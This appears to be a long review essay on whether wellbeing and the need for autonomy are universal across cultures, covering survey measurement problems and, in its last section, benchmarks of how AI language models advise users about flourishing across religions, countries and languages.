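Suppose two brothers in Seoul both do what their father tells them, and each rates his reasons for obeying from 1 to 5. The older brother believes in respecting his father, and gives P = 1, G = 2, I = 5 and F = 4. His score, 2F + I − G − 2P, is 8 + 5 − 2 − 2 = 9. The younger brother is afraid of his father, and gives P = 5, G = 4, I = 2 and F = 1, so his score is 2 + 2 − 4 − 10 = −10. The brothers are equally obedient, but Deci and Ryan's theory predicts that the older one has higher wellbeing.

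As the theory predicts, Chirkov and colleagues found that in all four countries, people who followed practices more willingly had higher wellbeing, whether the practices were individualist or collectivist. The link was similar for men and women. This is better evidence than a correlation between wellbeing and "freedom", because someone who gladly puts her family first can still score high on willingness.

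People in all four countries also followed egalitarian practices more willingly than hierarchical ones. This is a difficulty for relativists who think people flourish under whatever arrangements their culture favours. Hierarchy seems harder to accept, but this doesn't show that it always harms people, since many may accept it willingly.

In *Cultural Context and Psychological Needs in Canada and Brazil*, Chirkov, Ryan and Willness (2005) repeated the test with students in both countries. Again, students who followed their culture's practices more willingly had higher wellbeing. Students in both countries also accepted egalitarian practices more readily than hierarchical ones. Brazil is a useful addition because much of the debate compares Americans with East Asians.

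These studies share weaknesses with other research on needs. The first averaged only about 140 people per country and relied on people's own reports of both their reasons and their wellbeing.

*General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2018), a meta-analysis that combines studies from the United States and East Asia, helps with the first problem. It found a moderate correlation between satisfaction of the need for autonomy and subjective wellbeing, with no reliable difference between the two regions. This counts against the claim that autonomy matters only in the West, but most of the evidence is correlational. The effects can also differ even when the correlations are equal. If people in one country differ less in autonomy, the same correlation may mean that each extra point of autonomy goes with a larger difference in wellbeing there.

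Tang and colleagues tested older people, whom most of this research leaves out. They surveyed 510 retired people in China and 170 in France, with average ages of 68 and 71. They predicted from the critics' theory that autonomy would matter more to the wellbeing of the French and relatedness more to that of the Chinese, but found neither difference. Competence was the only need whose link with wellbeing clearly varied, and it mattered more in China. However, students recruited some of the Chinese participants from their own grandparents, and others came from leisure clubs, so the sample probably left out many isolated people.

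Some comparisons do not favour the universalists. Tang and colleagues describe a study by Balkir and colleagues in which German women's wellbeing was linked to autonomy but not to relatedness, while Turkish women's was linked to relatedness but not to autonomy. They also cite Wang and colleagues' finding that parents' support for their children's autonomy helped children in both the United States and China, but generally helped more in the United States. The result for Turkish women supports relativism about causes, while the research on parents fits the middle view better.

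### Does willing acceptance explain too much?

Universalists can reconcile most of the critics' findings with a need for autonomy by saying that the Asian American children willingly accepted their mothers' choices, that the Indians willingly did their duty, and that neither group needed to be independent. But if universalists can call any contented person willing, their theory rules out nothing. Iyengar and Lepper's experiment can't settle whether the children were willing, because the researchers didn't ask them.

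*Who Makes the Choice?* (Bao and Lam, 2008) reports four small studies of Chinese fifth-graders. The studies measured separately how close the children felt to the adult choosing for them and how willingly the children acted. Children who felt close to the adult were about equally motivated whoever chose, while those who did not were more motivated when they chose for themselves. In both groups, children who acted more willingly were more motivated. The universalists' explanation is therefore more than an after-the-fact excuse, since it led to a prediction that could have failed.

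We can state the disagreement more precisely by giving willingness and independence separate coefficients within each culture:

wellbeing = a + b × willingness + c × independence

Priya acts more willingly than Dev, who is more independent. Deci and Ryan claim that people everywhere do better when they act willingly, but they make no such claim about independence. Many of the critics' findings suggest that independence helps a lot in the United States but helps little, or even does harm, in India and among Asian Americans. Both sides could be right, unless the critics also claim that people in some cultures do about as well when they act under pressure as when they act willingly.

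As with the religious order, the universalists' case would be weaker if people who felt forced to obey did as well as those who obeyed gladly. An experiment could be more convincing, for example if some schools explained their rules and asked for pupils' opinions, and pupils then followed the rules more willingly but were no better off. Balkir and colleagues' result for Turkish women points against the universalists, but Chirkov and colleagues found the opposite in Turkey, so neither result is decisive.

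The critics' case would be much weaker if the effect of independence on well-being (c) were as large in India as in the United States. For example, researchers might find that Indians who choose their own careers are better off than equally willing Indians whose parents choose for them, by as much as in the United States. Independence would then seem to be good for Indians whether or not their culture prizes it. Few studies separate the effect of independence from that of willingness in this way. Present evidence favors the universalists on willingness and the critics on independence.

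The universalists succeed only by defending a need for willingness, which is much weaker than a need for freedom. Amina's in-laws decide where she works and how she spends her wages. If she sincerely endorses this, she has autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, even if she could never have lived differently. Her willingness may be an adaptive preference, formed because she had no alternatives. A questionnaire about her reasons would not show this, since never having been able to question a custom can itself lead people to think it is important and fits their values.

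Acting willingly means endorsing what one does, even when one would rather do something else. The claim that people everywhere need it is therefore different from the unsurprising claim that they prefer to do what they feel like doing. A father who gets up at three in the morning to feed his baby would rather stay in bed, yet he may fully endorse getting up. The theory predicts that this does him less harm than getting up at three because his manager has threatened to fire him.

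### Autonomy and dependence in Bangladesh

Most of these studies compare students, schoolchildren or people with comfortable lives. *Autonomy or Dependence – or Both?* (Devine, Camfield and Gough, 2008) draws on research into wellbeing in Bangladesh, a much poorer society. Gough had already argued, with Doyal, that autonomy is a basic need. Bangladesh is a hard case for that view because relationships there are often hierarchical, and many people depend on family or richer patrons for security.

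Devine and colleagues conclude that autonomy matters in Bangladesh too, but that people pursue it through relationships that also make them dependent. Suppose a landless labourer relies on a landowner for work, loans and protection. In return, the labourer votes as the landowner wishes and turns up whenever he is called. Without this patron he would be more independent, but a bad harvest might leave him unable to feed his children or keep them in school. Giving up some independence lets him do other things he cares about.

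This kind of research can show what autonomy means to people and how they try to get it, which a translated questionnaire might miss, but it can't measure how much autonomy adds to wellbeing in Bangladesh compared with Britain.

The labourer's case also divides universalists. If he is loyal to the landowner and values the relationship, he meets Deci and Ryan's standard for autonomy. Doyal and Gough would also ask whether he has real opportunities to do things that matter to him. If the landowner's protection is his only defence against hunger, he may have very few, and so lack some of the autonomy they think everyone needs, even if he serves willingly.

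## How far wellbeing scores can be compared, and how much cultures differ

Universalists and relativists both rely heavily on translated questionnaires. Universalists use them to argue that money or friends are associated with a better life in many countries, and relativists to argue that Icelanders' ideal level of happiness is higher than Ghanaians'. If a score of 7 in Accra doesn't mean the same as a 7 in Reykjavik, some of these findings are unreliable. Others may still hold because they only compare people within the same country.

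### Three steps to comparable scores

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it works in the same way in different groups. To test for this, researchers usually assume that a person's answer to each statement depends on how satisfied she really is:

answer = a + b × satisfaction + error

The intercept, a, is the answer we would expect from someone whose satisfaction is zero. The loading, b, is how much the answer rises for each extra point of satisfaction. Researchers then check three things in order:

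1. The structure is the same, so that in every group all the statements reflect one underlying thing, such as life satisfaction (configural invariance).
2. The loadings are the same (metric invariance).
3. The intercepts are the same (scalar invariance).

The table shows how people in three imaginary countries would answer one statement, ignoring error.

| Real satisfaction | Country A (a = 1, b = 1) | Country B (a = 0, b = 1) | Country C (a = 3, b = 0.5) |
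|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

A and B have the same loading but different intercepts. People whose real satisfaction is 6 answer 7 in A and 6 in B, so a ranking would wrongly put A ahead. But if marriage raises satisfaction by two points, it raises answers by two points in both countries, so comparing married and single people within each country gives the right result. In C, where people avoid the ends of the scale, marriage raises answers by only one point. A researcher would still find that married people are more satisfied, but would wrongly conclude that marriage matters half as much in C as in A.

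Universalists and relativists therefore need the same steps for the same kinds of claim.

| What has to be the same | Universalist claim that needs it | Relativist claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | People with friends are more satisfied in every country. | Friends go with satisfaction in some countries but not in others. |
| Structure and loadings | Friends make about as much difference everywhere. | Friends make more difference in some cultures than in others. |
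| Structure, loadings and intercepts | Migrants become as satisfied as people born in their new country. | Icelanders idealize more happiness than Ghanaians. |

Nobody can observe real satisfaction, so researchers test for invariance by comparing answers to different statements. If Germans and Koreans who answer four statements alike give very different answers to the fifth, the fifth probably works differently in the two countries. But if modesty lowers Koreans' answers to all five by about the same amount, the gaps between their answers stay about the same, so researchers can't detect the bias with this test and Koreans look less satisfied. Researchers also can't use the test on a single question, such as the Cantril ladder.

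### Where comparisons of averages fail

Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025), in *Life satisfaction around the world*, tested the Satisfaction with Life Scale on 56,968 adults in 65 nations and 40 languages. They grouped people by country and the language they answered in, which gave 72 groups.

The scale passed the tests for structure and loadings but failed the one for intercepts. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers look for about 0.95, the model scored 0.98 when only the structure had to be the same, 0.96 when the loadings also had to be equal, and 0.85 when the intercepts did too. All five statements were fully comparable in only seven of the 72 groups, including those in Cyprus, Lithuania and Serbia. The scale passed all three tests when Swami and colleagues compared women with men, or younger adults with older ones.

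The most problematic statement was "The conditions of my life are excellent". Some people may think they can be satisfied without excellent conditions, and "excellent" may be a stronger word in some languages than in others. Swami and colleagues also cite interviews in which Germans related life satisfaction to basic needs, such as having a place to live, while Chinese participants talked about good living conditions, such as a high income. A German and a Chinese respondent could therefore give the same answer while judging their lives by different standards.

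To compare averages anyway, Swami and colleagues left out three groups and used only the two most comparable statements, one about being satisfied with one's life and the other about life being mostly "close to my ideal". They also tried alignment, a method that minimises differences in loadings and intercepts between groups. The two methods ranked the groups similarly, with an agreement of 0.92 out of 1. But "close to my ideal" is awkward to rely on here, because relativists think ideals differ between cultures, and a woman who hopes for little can be as close to her ideal as a woman who hopes for a lot.

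The samples were not comparable either. The Japanese sample was all women, with an average age of 49, while the Pakistani sample was 28 per cent women, with an average age of 21. Even with a perfect questionnaire, these samples could not have shown whether Japanese people are less satisfied than Pakistanis.

### Three cultures in one country

Researchers can sometimes repair a questionnaire by removing a statement. In *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* (2026), Hopwood, Son and colleagues gave the same five statements to 1,912 adults. They recruited Oshiwambo speakers in the rural north, Khoekhoe speakers in towns and villages elsewhere, and English speakers in and around the capital, Windhoek.

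Answers to the statement "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" were almost unrelated to answers to the other four among Oshiwambo speakers, and only weakly related in the other groups. "Living one's life over" is an English idiom, and many participants found it strange, thought about it for a long time and asked the interviewers what it meant. Once Hopwood and colleagues removed the statement, the remaining four passed all three tests.

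English speakers were the most satisfied, with an average of 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.7 for Khoekhoe speakers and 3.6 for Oshiwambo speakers. They were also richer and better educated, and they filled in the questionnaire on paper, while interviewers read it aloud to the other two groups. People may answer differently on paper than they would to a stranger, so part of the gap could come from the method.

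Khoekhoe and Oshiwambo speakers were both interviewed, so the difference in method can't explain why their results differed. The correlation between income and life satisfaction was 0.33 among Khoekhoe speakers but 0.15 among Oshiwambo speakers. For health, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.07, the second too small to distinguish from zero. Hopwood and colleagues suggest that relationships, obligations to the community and spiritual life may matter more to Oshiwambo speakers, but they did not measure these. Since the loadings were the same, these differences in correlation are reasonable evidence that income and health are more closely tied to satisfaction in some cultures than in others, as the middle view predicts. More education went with higher satisfaction to about the same degree in all three groups.

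### Do the statements describe the same happiness?

A scale can be comparable across cultures and still leave out what people in some cultures mean by happiness. In *Happiness around the world*, Gardiner, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared a four-item American scale of independent happiness with Hitokoto and Uchida's nine-item Japanese scale of interdependent happiness among 15,368 people, mostly students, in 63 countries.

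They measured how coherent each scale was, meaning how consistently people answered its items, rather than which country was happiest. If students who agree with one item are no more likely to agree with the others, the items probably don't describe a single thing those students recognise as happiness. The table shows average coherence in some regions, on an index from 0 to 1.

| Region | American scale | Japanese scale |
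|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| East Asia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Latin America | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| South and Southeast Asia | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Middle East | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Africa | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The American scale was more coherent in countries culturally closer to the United States (a correlation of 0.57), while the coherence of the Japanese scale was unrelated to cultural closeness. Gardiner and colleagues conclude that independent happiness is the more Western idea and that the Japanese scale may be more universal.

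Part of this difference may come from one badly worded item. The American scale's last item describes people who are generally not very happy and asks how far this is true of the respondent, so a happy person has to give a low number. In Kenya, what the items had in common explained at least half of the variation in answers to each of the other three, but only 5 per cent for the last item. For that item, the figure was 2 per cent in Pakistan and only 32 per cent in the United States. One bad item also affects a four-item scale more than a nine-item one. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the other three items were also weakly related in India and Senegal.

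The contrast between East and West was surprisingly small. The American scale was almost as coherent in Japan (0.84) as in the United States (0.87), and the Japanese scale was almost as coherent in the United States (0.84) as in Japan (0.86). In all 63 countries, people who scored higher on one scale also tended to score higher on the other. After Gardiner and colleagues allowed for measurement error, this correlation averaged 0.79, but it was only 0.31 in Indonesia and 0.36 in Uganda.

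The two scales mostly identify the same people as happy, which supports universalism, but both work least well in Africa. Gardiner and colleagues suspect that both miss something important there, but can't say what. Student samples probably understate how much cultures differ. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, which used data from 95 countries, found that highly educated people are culturally closer to Western countries than their less educated compatriots are.

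### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Some prefer the middle, some the ends, and some use only a few round numbers. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) examines this in the Global Flourishing Study, whose participants answered both the ladder question and the life satisfaction question.

In Japan and Argentina, people mostly gave the same or similar answers to the ladder and life satisfaction questions. In Egypt, the most common answer for life satisfaction was 10 at every step of the ladder, and 14 per cent of all respondents answered 5 on the ladder and 10 for satisfaction. In Tanzania, most people chose 0, 5 or 10. Among those who put themselves at the bottom of the ladder, the most common answer for satisfaction was also 0, but nearly half as many answered 10. It is hard to see how any idea of the good life could make someone completely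 satisfied with the worst life she can imagine for herself, so some respondents may have been answering almost at random.

Habits like these can move a country far up or down a ranking, but they seem to affect findings about what goes with a satisfying life less. The same paper estimates how 15 personal characteristics and circumstances, such as income, marriage and unemployment, are related to answers to each question in each of the 22 countries. Of the 330 pairs of estimates, only one clearly clashed, for gender in Tanzania. Even in Egypt, where the two averages were 2.7 points apart, the same circumstances went with higher answers to both questions. But the estimates varied widely between countries, so the agreement between questions doesn't show that circumstances matter equally everywhere.

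Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the effect of response habits. One is to subtract one of a person's answers from another, as Krys and colleagues did with ideals for oneself and one's family. Another is to use evidence other than surveys. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compares online indicators of countries' wellbeing with answers to the World Values Survey. Iran and Turkey look unhappy online but close to average in the survey, while Greece looks happy online but below average in the survey. Customs about what to reveal probably affect both sources, so we can't treat either as correct.

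### How much of the variation lies between countries

Suppose researchers solve all these problems and find that people in one country would ideally be happier than people in another. We would still need to know whether this difference is large beside the differences among people in the same country. A common measure is the share of variance between countries:

share = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

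Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The share of variance between countries would be 100 per cent if answers differed between countries but not within them, and zero if every country had the same average.

If two countries of equal size have average ideal levels of happiness of 7.0 and 6.2, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points in each, the difference between the countries accounts for just under 4 per cent of the total variance in answers. Each average is 0.4 points from the midpoint, so the variance between the countries is 0.4², or 0.16. The variance within them is 2², or 4, which makes the total 4.16, and 0.16 ÷ 4.16 is about 0.038.

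If 1,000 people were surveyed in each country, the 0.8-point gap would be about nine times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But knowing someone's country would barely help us guess their answer, since the typical error would fall only from 2.04 points to 2.00. The gap in this example is 0.4 standard deviations, about the size that Hornsey and colleagues found between holistic and other cultures.

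The next table shows how much two such populations overlap for different gaps, assuming answers follow a bell curve. "Overlap" is the percentage of people in one country whom we could pair with someone in the other who gave the same answer.

| Gap in standard deviations | Share of variance between countries | Overlap | People in the lower country who are above the higher country's average |
|---|---|---|---|
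| 0.2 | 1% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 4% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 69% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 45% | 7% |

Modest gaps between countries matter more at the extremes. In the example, about 16 per cent of people in the first country would choose a level of happiness above 9, compared with 8 per cent in the second. A visitor who noticed only these people would find twice as many in the first country and might think the two cultures very different.

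### Values, ideals and priorities

For most of what psychologists measure, differences between countries account for only a small share of the variation. *Personality traits across countries* puts that share at 1.8 per cent on average for personality. It was about 8 per cent for life satisfaction in the Global Flourishing Study, and about 2 per cent for how far people put their family's happiness above their own in the 49-country survey of ideals.

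People differ in how satisfied they think a perfect person would be, and we can also roughly estimate the share of that variation that lies between countries. In the same 49 countries, the gap between northwestern Europe and the rest was 0.94 points, or 1.93 times the standard deviation of the country averages. That standard deviation was therefore about 0.49 points, compared with 1.86 points for individual answers. The share is then 0.49² ÷ 1.86², or about 7 per cent. It could be as high as 13 per cent if Krys and colleagues measured the spread of averages separately within each group of countries, as researchers often do. So ideals of happiness vary more between countries than personality does, but most of the disagreement about them is still between people in the same country.

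The same seems to be true of values in general. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets that each measured values differently. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the others covered representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries worldwide. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and they ruled out response styles as the explanation. People almost everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence, the three needs in self-determination theory.

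Conformity was the only kind of value that looked likely to be shared within a culture but not with other cultures. This complicates the dispute about places where people don't prize autonomy, because countries may differ more in how much people value fitting in than in how much they value autonomy. Many people evidently value both.

People who share a value might still disagree about what it means. Two people may both value loyalty, for example, but one may be thinking of her employer and the other of her clan. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* compares the examples that people in different countries give of the same values. Most examples varied more within countries than between them, and people could usually tell which value an example from another country was meant to illustrate.

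These results weaken the version of the middle view on which weights depend mainly on culture, because a culture's average weights seem to predict any one person's weights poorly. Religion may be an exception, since people in different countries ranked it very differently.

### What the share leaves out

Cultural psychologists can reply that much of culture's influence lies outside individual attitudes, in laws, pensions and customs of inheritance. These affect nearly everyone in a country, including people who would rather live under different ones. Suppose Danes and Bangladeshis gave identical answers about how much family matters to them, so that the share of variance between the two countries was zero. A Danish widow still has a state pension, while a Bangladeshi widow may depend on her sons for food, so a son who moves abroad and stops writing can do far more harm in Bangladesh.

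Culture also consists of shared meanings, which people can understand without endorsing. In a town where people see an unmarried daughter's leaving home as an insult to her parents, half the residents may consider the custom absurd. They and the daughter still know how the neighbours will interpret her leaving. A survey of the residents' personal values would show deep disagreement but would not reveal that they all live with the same custom.

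Countries are also a rough proxy for cultures. In Hopwood and colleagues' study, English and Oshiwambo speakers in Namibia differed in life satisfaction by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but a comparison of countries would count this gap as variation within Namibia. The share of variation that lies between countries therefore understates how much cultures differ, though some of this gap is probably due to income.

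The reply shows that culture can greatly affect how people's lives go even when their values are much the same. But universalists already accept that what is good for people varies with their circumstances, including local institutions and customs, so relativists about the components of wellbeing need to show more than this. A culture's ideals can decide what is good for its members only if some set of ideals belongs to the culture. On most of the questions researchers have asked, though, members of a culture disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with foreigners.

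## What tests show about AI models and different ideas of wellbeing

A chatbot that advises people about marriage, money or grief favours some ideas of a good life over others, whether or not its developers intended this. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure which ideas models favour. Some grade a model's advice against a list of components of wellbeing. Others test how well models predict people's life satisfaction, or whether advice changes with the user's country or language. These tests examine what models write, mostly for imaginary users, so they can't show whether the advice improved anyone's life.

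### Seven dimensions of flourishing

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. The benchmark scores language models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Gloo, a company that makes technology for churches and other Christian organisations, led the project. Its partners were Valkyrie Intelligence, an AI consultancy, and Biblica, a Bible publisher.

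The first six dimensions come from VanderWeele's work at Harvard. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, although VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. They did so partly because the Barna Group, which researches religion, had found that active churchgoers tend to flourish in other respects. That correlation doesn't show that faith is itself a component of wellbeing. Their better reason is that many religious people consider closeness to God central to a good life. But the benchmark applies the same list to advice for everyone, religious or not.

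It has 1,229 questions, and more than three-quarters have a fixed correct answer. The rest are open, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Language models grade the open answers, with instructions to act as experts in each dimension. A model judging one dimension can also grade answers to questions about another, so advice about retirement savings may gain or lose points for what it says about family.

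Some of the fixed answers are explicitly based on American standards. More than a fifth of all the questions come from a set of moral scenarios in which the model must judge what is clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". A model can therefore score well on character by knowing what Americans consider wrong.

Hilliard and colleagues combine the seven dimension scores using a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root. They chose it so that strength in one dimension would not make up for weakness in another. With only two dimensions, scores of 90 and 10 would have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30 (√(90 × 10)), and a zero in either would make the overall score zero.

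Using the geometric mean instead of an ordinary average made little difference to the scores that models actually got. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 28 models, with 72 out of 100. It scored 88 for finances but only 43 for faith, and an ordinary average of its seven scores would have been about 73. The geometric mean also treats the dimensions as equally important, because a 10 per cent improvement in any dimension raises the total by the same amount. Faith therefore counts as much as health, although people in different countries rank religion very differently.

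Models averaged 35 for faith, by far their lowest score, and ignorance only partly explains it. o3 answered 74 per cent of the factual questions about religion correctly, but scored 43 on open questions about faith, and 25 when the faith judges graded its answers to questions about other things. That last score counts against the model only if advice about, say, an unhappy marriage should discuss faith when the user hasn't mentioned it.

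Hilliard and colleagues concede that the models they use as judges were trained mainly on English text, which may bias the scores towards Western ideas of wellbeing. They also say that researchers would have to follow people over time to find out whether a model's advice helps them flourish.

### The same questions under a Christian standard

Gloo later built a Christian version of the benchmark, with contributors from Biblica and the WinShape Foundation, a Christian charity. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. They cut the number of questions to 807, made more of them open-ended, and tested 20 models. The AI judges applied two standards, the general one and a Christian one based on beliefs that Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share. The questions and arithmetic were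 the same for both, and only the judges' roles and grading criteria changed.

| Dimension | General standard | Christian standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Character | 66 | 56 | −10 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 | −11 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 | −16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 | −19 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 | −21 |
| Faith | 79 | 48 | −31 |
| Overall | 78 | 61 | −17 |

Every model scored 10 to 22 points lower under the Christian standard. One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer described forgiveness as good for the user's own healing and suggested a journal or a therapist. It did well under the general standard and badly under the Christian one. The Christian judges preferred an answer that quoted the Bible on forgiving as we have been forgiven, and suggested prayer and a pastor. Both answers encouraged the user to forgive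 and said this need not mean making up with the friend. They differed mainly in their reasons, much as a hedonist and an objective list theorist may recommend the same friendship for different reasons.

Skytland and colleagues conclude that models default to "procedural secularism", meaning they avoid religious claims, emphasise individual choice and use the language of therapy. The forgiveness answer fits this description. But the 17-point drop is weak evidence for it, because almost any set of answers will lose points when judges look for something the models weren't asked to include. A Buddhist or Confucian standard might have produced a similar drop. Skytland and colleagues suggest building versions of the test for other traditions, which would show whether the models' answers are closer to some traditions than to others.

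They also didn't test requests for a Christian answer, although they note that models can give one. The person in the example never mentioned religion. A devout user might find the first answer shallow, and an atheist might find the second intrusive.

Among the separate dimensions, health fell by only 5 points, because Christian and secular advice about looking after the body is largely the same. The two standards differ most on faith, happiness and meaning, so people who hold them could accept much of the same practical advice but disagree about its purpose.

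Scores also depend on the questions. o3 scored 72 on the original benchmark and 84 on the revised one under the general standard. GPT-4o mini also rose 12 points, from 53 to 65. Revising the benchmark changed these models' scores nearly as much as changing the judges' religion did.

### Simulated conversations

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested conversations of up to six turns, because most people who ask a chatbot for advice reply to what it says. They took 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Each metric describes one behaviour, either desirable, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, or harmful, such as claiming to understand users better than their family does. For each metric they wrote three scenarios, each in a teenage and an adult version, and ran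 them all with ten models, producing 48,540 conversations. One language model played the user and another judged the result.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures and to keep trying when a model resisted, and reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71 per cent of the conversations they checked. The results therefore don't show how often chatbots behave harmfully in ordinary conversations.

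In one conversation, a user was choosing between a stable but stagnant job and a better one that would mean moving away from family and friends, much like the engineer's choice. GPT-5.6 Terra first asked questions and suggested a way to compare the options. When the user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure because the model chose for the user.

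A critic might object that this metric assumes a Western ideal of independence, since many people are content to let others choose for them. But the evidence for that is about choices made by parents, relatives and classmates. The Asian American children in Iyengar and Lepper's experiment did worst when a stranger chose for them, and a chatbot may be more like a stranger than like a relative or classmate.

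The models did worse than average at avoiding harm in matters of culture and identity. They showed the desirable behaviour, such as recognising what a custom means to people, in 70.8 per cent of these evaluations, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 36.1 per cent. One fault was treating culture as a commodity.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that no account of flourishing is accepted in every culture, that one group's criteria may not suit another, and that their metrics cover a limited range of cultures and languages. The scenarios varied the user's age but not the user's country, so the results can't show whether the same behaviour helps people in one culture and harms them in another. Experts also often disagreed about whether a model had behaved as a metric described. On four metrics that several of them rated, any two agreed between 44 and 73 per cent of the time.

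### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

A model's predictions of people's life satisfaction can show what it treats as good for them, and researchers can check the predictions against people's real answers. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used World Values Survey data on 64,000 people, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. They gave four models details about each person, such as age, income, health, religion and country, and asked how satisfied the person was with life on a scale from 0 to 10.

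The researchers compared the models with ordinary regression, whose predictions were wrong by 1.37 points on average. The language models were wrong by between 1.57 points (GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3) and 1.80 points (Gemma 3). The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the answers of 80 per cent of the sample before testing it on the rest, and they did not fit the language models in this way. Because of this, and because all four models are far behind the leading ones of 2026, the pattern of their errors is more interesting than the size.

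The errors were largest for the least satisfied people, who had answered 4 or lower. Errors also tended to be larger in poorer countries and those where fewer people use the internet, probably because these countries supply less of the text that models learn from.

The models also made countries look too similar. After Pataranutaporn and colleagues adjusted for people's circumstances, actual differences from the United States ranged from 2.1 points below to 1.0 above, while the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. The models missed the unusually high satisfaction of Mexicans and Colombians and much of the low satisfaction of Ethiopians and Zimbabweans. Some of these gaps may come from how people use rating scales, so a model that missed them was not necessarily wrong about how people's lives were going.

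The models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. Three of the four also gave too much to education. In the survey, extra income was associated with a larger rise in satisfaction in less developed countries than in more developed ones, but the models predicted almost the same rise in both. Their predictions implied that the same causes work equally strongly everywhere, which few universalists believe.

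Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that models were relying on how people talk about things like education rather than on how those things relate to satisfaction. To test this, they gave models fake research papers linking absurd habits to life satisfaction. In one scenario, listening to unicorn voices was linked to higher satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama then extended the pattern to habits that were not in the papers, such as keeping a dragon, based on how similar the wording was. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this much less.

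The researchers then tried to correct an error in Claude's predictions by telling it, accurately, that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Its predictions for people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe fell and became more accurate, though they were still too high. But its predictions for people in other regions, including Latin America, also changed, as did the weight it gave to details such as income and health.

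### Advice for users in different countries

A model may know how countries differ but not use that knowledge when it gives advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage, an eldest child who wants to move abroad, and disagreement with a manager. The prompts covered ten countries and seven languages. AI judges scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared these scores with World Values Survey answers rescaled to the same range.

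The models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. By topic, it was largest on women's careers and arranged marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the survey answers implied.

In Japan the gap was reversed, at −0.43 points, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes of the Japanese as group-minded. A simpler explanation is that everyone got the same moderately individualist advice. Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries and Nigeria the least, so the same advice would seem too collectivist for the Japanese and too individualist for Nigerians, without any stereotyping. The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret, because a judge's score for a piece of advice and a nation's average opinion about divorce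 measure different things.

All three models gave more collectivist advice when the prompt named the user's country, as in "I am from India". Language had a smaller and less consistent effect. Among prompts that named the country, writing in the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, and it made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's.

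Other studies also find that switching languages is an unreliable way to adapt a model to a culture. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found no significant difference between the values models expressed in English and in Chinese, for most models and most kinds of value. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), models used fewer words for excited feelings when they described an ideal state in Chinese, as Tsai's research on ideal feelings would suggest. But they also rated calm as less ideal in Chinese than in English, the opposite of what that research predicts.

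Developers can instead tell a model to answer as a native speaker of some language. Won (2026) tested this in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, using 600 questions about relationships, 13 languages and eight models. Models posing as native speakers often used warmer language than models answering in the language itself, but their advice was less concrete. They also recommended different actions, more often confronting someone than redirecting the situation. So a user in Seoul could get different advice depending on the developer's method, and the study doesn't show which method's advice is closer to what Koreans would tell each other.

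Users don't always say where they are from, but their messages often contain clues. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) used names, phone numbers, postal codes and pictures of everyday objects as clues to the user's country. Models could work out the cultural context but did not use it in their answers.

### Adapting to a group or to a person

Advice that fits a country's average may not fit the person who asked. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, using seven models and 1,000 people from the World Values Survey. The models answered 55 questions about values, first with no information about the person and then with a short profile that included age, education, occupation and continent. The profile made five models' answers more like the person's own.

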